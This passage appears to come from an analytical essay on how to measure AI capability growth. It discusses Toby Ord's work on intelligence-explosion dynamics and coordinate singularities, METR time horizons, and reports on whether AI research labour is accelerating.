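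Loss has a fixed unit and doesn't depend on a choice of test questions the way a benchmark does, so this is good evidence that something sped up. But loss can't fall at a constant rate forever, because it has a floor. We could instead measure the distance to the floor and count how often it halves, but nobody knows exactly where the floor is. As with Υ and its unknown ceiling, a small error in the estimated floor could make a steady trend look like an acceleration or slowdown. Lewis compares loss to human reaction time, which scientists can measure precisely and which is somewhat related to intelligence, although someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as intelligent.

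### Growth equations without a chosen measure

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord analyses which kinds of feedback could make AI capability grow to infinity in finite time. He defines the growing quantity, A, only as "some measure of the cognitive capability of an AI system", because researchers don't agree on what intelligence is, and even if they agreed on how to rank all AI systems, it would be unclear which numbers to give them. He gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

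Some economic models avoid the difficulty by defining A as computational efficiency, which determines how much AI labour a given amount of compute supplies. Ord finds this clever but points out that these models describe an explosion of efficiency or labour and do not model the growth of intelligence itself.

Ord can leave the measure A unspecified because some conclusions hold for many measures. Suppose A grows at the rate A², which makes it hyperbolic, and let B be its logarithm. B then grows at the rate e^B. The two curves differ, but both reach infinity at the same moment because the logarithm of a quantity grows without limit whenever the quantity does. Choosing between A and B can change whether growth is exponential, but not whether there is a singularity. Ord calls two measures similar if each grows without limit whenever the other does.

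An unbounded rescaling of a bounded score can go to infinity while the score itself only reaches its ceiling. Ord gives the example of a system whose average time between failures goes to infinity while its percentage of correct answers reaches 100%, as in Hutter's chess world. He calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for a singularity that exists only because of how we measure. For this reason, he thinks METR's time horizon is probably the wrong tool for detecting an intelligence explosion. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of tasks in METR's suite, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

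Ord's main result concerns time, which does have an agreed unit. AI systems improve in rounds, and designing and training a successor takes some time in each round. Ord proves that A can become infinite in finite time (a singularity) only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period and the gains add up without limit. If each round takes half as long as the last, a gain of one unit per round is enough. If no round can ever take less than a week, there is no singularity, however large the gains are. Ord considers some minimum time very likely and expects growth to settle into a fast exponential before it levels off. With Υ as the measure, the gains can't add up without limit, so even infinitely many rounds would not produce a singularity.

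Forecasters who need numbers must specify A. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a report on Anthropic in which METR found that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That comparison relies partly on Anthropic's progress on Epoch AI's index, so it is sound only if equal steps on the index are equal steps in capability.

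*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which a higher ECI leads to more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort raises the ECI further. Davidson concludes that the first link is much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise in the ECI brought a large rise in labour. But whether the rise counts as moderate depends on the scale. If we used the horizon instead of the ECI, the rise would be enormous, so the first link would look weak. The last link would look correspondingly stronger, because the same effort would produce a much larger gain. The effect of labour on later labour would not change. We can therefore use research labour to ask whether the loop speeds up, without deciding how much more intelligent each new model is.
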